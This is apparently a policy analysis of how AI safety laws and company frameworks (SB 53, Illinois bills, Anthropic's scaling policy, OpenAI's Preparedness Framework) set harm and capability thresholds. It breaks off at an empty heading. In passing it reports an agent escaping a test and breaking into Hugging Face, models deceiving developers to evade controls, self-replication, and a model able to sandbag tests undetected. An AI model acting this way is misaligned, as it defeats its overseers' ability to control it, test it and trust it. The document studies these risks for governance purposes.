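The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate proposal, would use a harm threshold to protect companies. A developer would not be liable for a disaster with 100 or more casualties, or at least $1 billion in damage, if it had published and followed a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would not cover smaller disasters, so victims could still sue over an AI-enabled attack that killed 99 people.

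### What the threshold triggers

California defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The company must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents to the state. If its revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a safety framework. The final text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe the company's own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it handles such models. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

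The harm threshold therefore determines which risks these documents must cover, but it doesn't limit what the company may do. Suppose a company estimates that its new model has a 5% chance each year of helping someone kill more than 50 people. SB 1047 would have let the state argue that this risk was unreasonable and that the company could not release the model. Under SB 53, the company may release the model if its own framework allows it and it describes the risk honestly, although victims might later sue under other laws.

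The company must follow its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The company may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the same company $300 million. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

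Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company is following its framework even if that framework tolerates too much risk.

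Incident reports have a different threshold. In California, a developer must report within 15 days if it loses control of a model and even one person is killed or hurt. It must also report if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury. In Illinois, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both states require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

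A developer must report an incident in which a model deceives it to get round controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July draft of SB 53 would also have covered any loss of control that damaged property, but Wiener removed this when he limited several kinds of incident to those that hurt people. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and nobody was reported injured. Under the final law, OpenAI's duty to report this would probably depend on whether the agent had deceived the company. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to report it if the break-in damaged property.

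### What "foreseeable and material" demands

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model "will materially contribute" to a disaster. The law does not attach a probability to these words. In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, even if it has never happened. "Material" presumably excludes dangers too slight to matter. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people is foreseeable once somebody has described how it could happen, and most people would call it material. It is hard to say whether a one-in-a-million chance would count as foreseeable and material.

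New York's original bill was stricter about causation. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A 1% chance would be unlikely to meet that standard. California's wording lets the state ask developers about a danger much earlier, but it requires little more than a written answer.

The wording leaves the burden of proof largely open. A company could cite Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices as evidence that the biological risk is not material, and a critic could reply that the trial did not rule out a large effect. The law requires neither to prove the point. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. With evidence this ambiguous, the attorney general would have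 trouble showing that either interpretation was unreasonable.

The law is clearer about the baseline for marginal risk. A company may ignore the danger from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or a website. A competitor's model that gives the same instructions doesn't count, which prevents companies from lowering the standard for one another.

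A fall in share prices does not count as property damage under the law either. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a company for a week and cut its market value by $5 billion, but destroyed only $200 million of property, the attack would not meet the threshold.

### Three attacks with forty deaths each

When legislators lowered SB 53's casualty threshold, they also changed how to count casualties. The July draft covered combined harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law refers only to "a single incident". Suppose a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, hacks three hospitals in different months, and 40 patients die at each one when equipment fails. The total of 120 deaths is more than twice the final law's threshold, but no single attack reaches it.

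The table shows how three versions would probably treat this case and two others, assuming less than $1 billion of damage in total.

| Attacks | SB 53, July draft | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, 60 deaths | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Three attacks in one campaign, 40 deaths each | Counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Three unrelated attacks, 40 deaths each | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |

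The final law is stricter about a single large attack and more lenient about a series of smaller ones. The figures 100 and 50 alone don't show this. A court might treat three closely connected attacks as one incident, but a company would have a good argument against that because the legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

The gap matters less before a disaster than after one. A model that can kill 40 people in one hospital could probably kill 60 in a larger one, so a company assessing its risks would struggle to argue that the worst case falls just below the threshold. After an attack, the exact death toll may decide whether the company must report it. If the model escaped its developer's control, the company would have to report even a single death. If the model instead did what a criminal told it to do, the company would have to report "harm resulting from the materialization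 of a catastrophic risk". A lawyer could argue that this includes an attack that killed 40 people but might easily have killed 400.

Many plausible harms from AI would also be spread across many small incidents. If a faulty model gave fatally bad advice to one patient in each of 1,000 clinics, more people would die than in most plane crashes, but not in a single incident. The law's three categories (help with weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control) would probably exclude these deaths anyway. Legislators may have preferred to leave such cases to medical and product law, but reserving the word "catastrophic" for other harms can make these seem less serious.

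### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In Washington, proposals for AI safety range from President Trump's voluntary pact for tech companies to Senator Sanders's ban on superintelligence. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports its main provisions. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine AI developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators if this did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found that a model posed a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

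The draft's harm threshold is nearly the same as California's, at $1 billion of damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. On this description, the list is shorter than California's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the draft, the threshold could again be used to stop a release, as in SB 1047. But the draft would also prevent any other department or agency from suspending a model's development or use.

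TechSpot remarked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". A company spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and followed proposals Anthropic had been promoting since June. This reply does not explain why the threshold should be $1 billion or 50 people.

The joke is a little unfair, because any threshold has cases just below it, and other laws would still apply to them. A more serious problem is that severity and probability are separate. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $2 billion of damage, and another has a 20% chance of causing $900 million. The expected damage is $2,000 for the first and $180 million for the second. A rule based only on the largest possible loss would let the government block the first model but not the second.

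If the draft also borrows California's phrase "foreseeable and material", a judge could dismiss the one-in-a-million risk as immaterial. The judge still could not block the second model, because its damage would stay below $1 billion. The law could fix this by letting the government act on a smaller harm if it was more likely. For example, a judge might stop a release that added at least $50 million to the expected damage in the coming year, which would catch the second model but not the first. This would require a credible estimate of the probability. Such estimates are hard to make, which is probably part of why legislators have preferred to name an amount of damage.

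There is a reasonable case for letting a judge decide. A company has a financial interest in releasing its model and an administration may have political reasons to block it, while a federal judge is more independent of these interests. But the judge would need evidence before the release, when no one has yet been hurt, and would have to interpret a threshold that the main interested party had drafted. Anthropic also has reasons to limit other agencies' powers. In June, the government had suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, which an agency could not have done alone under the draft.

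### Who can change the numbers

California's legislators expected some of their thresholds to become outdated. They wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that this might require another law. They required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

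This process favours compute and revenue over tests of a model's abilities, because nobody can run those tests until the model exists. The department can still recommend such tests, and the committee's September analysis mentions capability-based criteria as a possibility. The legislature would then have to decide whether to adopt the department's recommendation.

The July draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation. Wiener replaced this power with recommendations as a concession to opponents. One democratic argument for the change is that elected representatives now have to vote on who the law covers. But the change also means that a threshold can stay in force for years after everyone agrees it is wrong, because the legislature is busy with something else.

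The harm threshold is not on the department's list. The legislature can change it at any time, but the law does not require anyone to review whether 50 people or $1 billion is still right. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 2035 will buy what about $744 million bought in 2025, so the damage threshold will gradually fall in real terms while the casualty threshold stays the same. In Illinois, by contrast, the emergency management agency must report on AI safety every year from 2029 and may recommend changes to any part of the law.

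Officials may affect the law more by how they apply it than by amending it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) identify some of the choices California still has to make, including how much detail to expect in safety frameworks and how to sort incident reports. They note that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, such as models that exploit unknown software flaws and enter other organisations' databases. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can improve itself without human researchers.

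The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. On this view, a weak rule is useful now if legislators can learn from it what a stronger one should contain. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure before anyone knows which limits make sense, but it depends on people outside the companies being able to judge what the companies disclose, and few can. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto, now works at Anthropic.

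## Anthropic: a scaling policy rewritten as models advanced

California lets large AI developers rewrite the safety frameworks they must follow. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic" far more narrowly than California does. It uses the word only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the legal definitions to separate documents.

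Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to test its models as it scaled them up, and not to train or release one that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still called this promise a "public commitment", but version 3.0 ended it in February 2026.

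### The sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. A model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if it could substantially help people cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself to other computers and survive there without human help.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts gains from better methods as well as from more calculation. The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer, so a model should fail at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that passed at 1 unit should therefore be safe up to 6 units, and Anthropic would test it again at 4.

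The buffer depended on a forecast that nobody knew how to make. Anthropic (2026) admits in its notes on each revision that it did not design its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these problems had little effect on the safety of its models. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and required only informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

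Anthropic was honest to drop a number it couldn't measure. But if nobody can tell how far a model is from a dangerous ability, that is a reason to want a wider margin, and the new version had no fixed margin.

Version 2.0 also turned the self-replication threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up work on safeguards, but the model would no longer automatically need ASL-3. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3. That may well be right, but the purpose of fixing a threshold in advance is to prevent this kind of revision.

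Version 2.0 also set a stricter burden of proof. Version 1.0 had only required a model to pass prescribed tests, but Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each threshold, so any doubt counted against the company.

### Stronger safeguards, narrower security

The new burden of proof had its first big effect in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It therefore released the model under ASL-3, even though it hadn't shown that the model had this ability. It added classifiers that block dangerous requests and strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights.

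Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 required. The security standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model.

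The argument has some force, but theft has worse consequences than a jailbreak. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, whereas a thief could permanently remove the model's safeguards and pass the model to anyone. The timing suggests that the company may have had trouble meeting the old standard. Anthropic acted on ambiguous evidence, as its rule required, but the safeguards it adopted had to meet a weaker standard than they would have two weeks earlier.

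### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ considerably. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not misuse or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. In its own plan, Anthropic promises "moonshot" research on security and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

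Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If it paused to build safeguards while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be more dangerous than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

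Another reason was that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. A declaration could force the company to stop, so everyone involved had a motive to interpret unclear evidence as reassuring. It is plausible that a policy with milder consequences would lead to more candid assessments, but those assessments would also have less effect on what the company does.

Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic must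 then match their standard, and delay if it can't.

Neither promise covers the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, in which careless rivals are close behind. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a company with poor safeguards. Anthropic's lead is not comfortable and not all its competitors are safe, so the policy allows it to continue. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic is still free to pause in such cases and would "strongly consider" it.

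*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the rewrite a mixed verdict. It welcomes the new safety roadmap and risk reports, though both depend largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it judges honesty about constraints better than a promise that a company won't keep. I agree, but the argument would be stronger if Anthropic had said which safeguards it didn't expect to be able to provide.

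Some later revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a report, which it was already doing, but also required it to show the full text to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff. Most of the stricter rules since 2025 concern what Anthropic must disclose and who checks it, while the biggest relaxation concerns when the company must stop.

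### What counts as automated research

Anthropic pays particular attention to AI that can do AI research, because such AI could improve models so quickly that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready. The company has found it very hard to define when this begins.

| Version | Test for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
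| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling must be in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must also double compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |

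The entry-level threshold became a problem first. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was managing the risk that a model might pursue dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, as it had promised the previous year.

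Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the entry-level threshold with a much higher one. It also dropped the requirement that Anthropic make a case that a model was far from the threshold. Under the current wording, the threshold counts as met "if we determine that" it is.

That can happen in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would count, but models that could replace only 95% of the staff would not, even if they were much cheaper.

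The other is that AI progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly include substantial automation of research. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Because these gains multiply, two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of this, because the company may lack the computers to test twice as many good ideas.

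Version 3.4 added that a constant pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI were sustaining it. Suppose the easy discoveries run out, so that the yearly gain would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, since two years at threefold also give a ninefold gain, but the observed pace would not change. The threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster pace. If other causes keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the steady trend could continue.

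This makes sense for a threshold about speed, but some dangers depend more on how much of the work AI does. If models produce half of a laboratory's progress, a misaligned model could tamper with its successors whether the total gain is ninefold or 81-fold. The policy's separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings covers part of this danger.

### Who decides

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They inform the board and the trust afterwards.

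The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to proceed. Anthropic must then also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. These requirements apply when the temptation to follow a careless rival is greatest. But the chief executive can avoid them by concluding that the absolute risk is low, so some of the old incentive to give a reassuring answer remains.

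Amodei and the officer, who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the trust.

### The Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, appeared in February. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by a model and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For new kinds of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, it rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic considered how much risk its models added to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The second question is a good test for a company that justifies its decisions by what others do.

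Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk", but they rate it in words. One reader might take "very low but not negligible" to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and another 1 in a million. The company concludes that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society. That conclusion is hard to check without even a rough probability.

In May the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research. It found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low, and agreed with that conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of employees who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly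 accelerating research before it could fully automate it. Anthropic prepared a revised text in response, as it had done after METR (2026) reviewed its sabotage report in March.

Anthropic's next report, in August, covered its models up to 15 July. It revealed that the company had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges involving contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those filters date from May 2025, so the gap must have included February 2026, when Anthropic listed them among its reasons for rating the risk from known weapons so low. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the gap may have added little danger, but readers of the February report had no way to know about it.

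Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models pursue harmful goals, from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports its "low" rating by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely. The report rates Anthropic's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such hidden misalignment did exist. The case therefore depends mainly on the models lacking the ability or inclination to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's ability to stop them.

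In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That argument gets weaker with each new model. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing unpublished examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

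### Just under two

In its August report, Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by less than the factor of two that would meet the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the report as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

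METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would turn a ninefold yearly gain into a 76-fold one, compared with 81-fold at the threshold, and no available measurement can reliably distinguish the two.

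In a longer investigation, METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with some 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. In the policy's example, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 would correspond to a yearly gain of anywhere from 11-fold to almost 600-fold.

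The threshold lies inside the range, as it did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, so the answer depends on the burden of proof. The 2024 rule would have required Anthropic to argue that it was comfortably below a doubling, and by the summer of 2026 it could hardly have done so. The 2026 rule allowed it to wait until it was satisfied that the doubling had happened or was coming.

Outsiders could not settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up. That worry is legitimate, since publishing the evidence might itself increase the danger, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential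 RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner compares three versions. In the first, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, on 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

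A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. The system card is compatible with the prospectus because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is one of the policy's better features, since a company that waits for benchmark results will learn about an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check, and the prospectus did not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

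Critics were not reassured. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers of the system card about automated research. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, condemned the company's pursuit of self-improving AI in a public statement. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI among the signatories. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage.

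Under the policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The plans also include testing its models systematically for dangerous goals and becoming better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already achieved the jailbreak goal for its bioweapon filters in October.

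A Risk Report requires outside review if it has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic made its determination about future models and its overall progress, so it is unclear whether this rule applies before a particular model crosses the threshold.

On 30 November Anthropic went beyond these plans and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that day, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argued for a slower pace and for laws limiting the speed of self-improvement. A pause in general release doesn't by itself slow research inside the company, where automated research would take place. The policy's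 plan for this threshold did not require the pause and contains no test for when to end it.

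## OpenAI: the first model to reach the "Critical" level

Three months before Anthropic's pause, OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra, under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that did call for a slowdown. "Critical" is the framework's highest level of danger, and no OpenAI model had reached it before. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be at that level.

### Medium to release, High to continue

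OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework in December 2023. It covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting on their own. OpenAI would rate each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, first for the model without safeguards, tuned to bring out its most dangerous abilities, and then for the model with safeguards.

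The limits applied to the second rating, which took safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was rated Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if every risk was rated High or lower. A project could therefore continue even if its model was Critical without safeguards, as long as OpenAI had safeguards ready by the time the model reached that level that would bring the rating down to High. Otherwise, OpenAI had to stop making the model more capable, though it could still work on making it safer.

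For cyberattacks, a Medium model might double the speed of a skilled attacker. A High model could find ways into well-defended targets without human help. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative".

Early readers liked the structure but thought the top levels were set too high. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the concern that a system might "kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category". Mowshowitz shared this concern in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and added that the framework would work only if the company honoured its spirit.

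### From a fixed level to a judgement

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium risk levels, which the company said had played no part in how it applied the policy. A model is now High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for that level.

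The release rule in the first version set a fixed limit, Medium, and checked it by repeating the same tests on the model with its safeguards on. In version 2, OpenAI rightly calls this method flawed. A model that refuses every test question will look harmless, even if a patient attacker could find a wording it accepts. Version 2 instead has OpenAI examine how each safeguard might fail, but it does not state how small the remaining risk must be.

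In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had strengthened the requirements for minimizing risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the new structure was more sensible, but objected that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI now has to explain its safeguards in more detail, but outsiders have no fixed standard to judge them by. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz also regretted that OpenAI had dropped the lower levels, because they had given people a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was.

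Version 2 defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, these thresholds are 40 and 200 times California's. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

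### Five tests for a risk

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. A plausible path must lead from the model's abilities to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure those abilities with tests that closely track the danger. The harm must also be severe, new (nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

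The measurability test seems reasonable, since a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger anything. But the most speculative risks are often the hardest to measure, and a risk that fails the test has no level at which OpenAI must act, so the lack of a good way to measure it has the same practical effect as evidence of safety.

Under the first version, a model was Critical if it could copy itself to other computers and survive there profitably with little human instruction. Version 2 moved this ability to a list of "research categories", because OpenAI thought its account of the danger was not yet mature enough. The company promises to study the risks in these categories and develop tests for them. Suppose its experts think there is a 5% chance that a new model could escape in this way, but have no reliable test. The first version would have required them to decide whether the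 model was Critical. Under version 2, they may carry on while they look for a test, unless the model reaches a threshold for one of the tracked risks.

The research list does have some effect. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI must also show that its safeguards would hold against a model acting on its own. But one item on the list, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, could make the measurements behind the tracked categories unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers told it to. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it can use a test that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, but neither remedy applies when sandbagging goes unsuspected.

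The tracked list now has three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. It removed persuasion from the framework entirely, arguing that persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole and did not fit the criteria. OpenAI did not specify which of the five tests persuasion failed, though it may have been the last, since propaganda usually works gradually. Mowshowitz found the argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed to the first version's description of Critical persuasion, an ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly do severe harm, even if the ability would be hard to test.

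### If a rival goes first

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must then judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

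The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the worst company, but lets it come close. If a rival blocked 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocked 99%, OpenAI could fall to 51% and still be more protective. The main restraint is therefore the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself. This is the usual difficulty with marginal risk. The clause differs from Anthropic's decision to end its promise to pause because it takes effect only after a rival has acted and OpenAI has said so publicly. OpenAI did not invoke it in its August and September announcements about Astra.

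### Astra, from August to September

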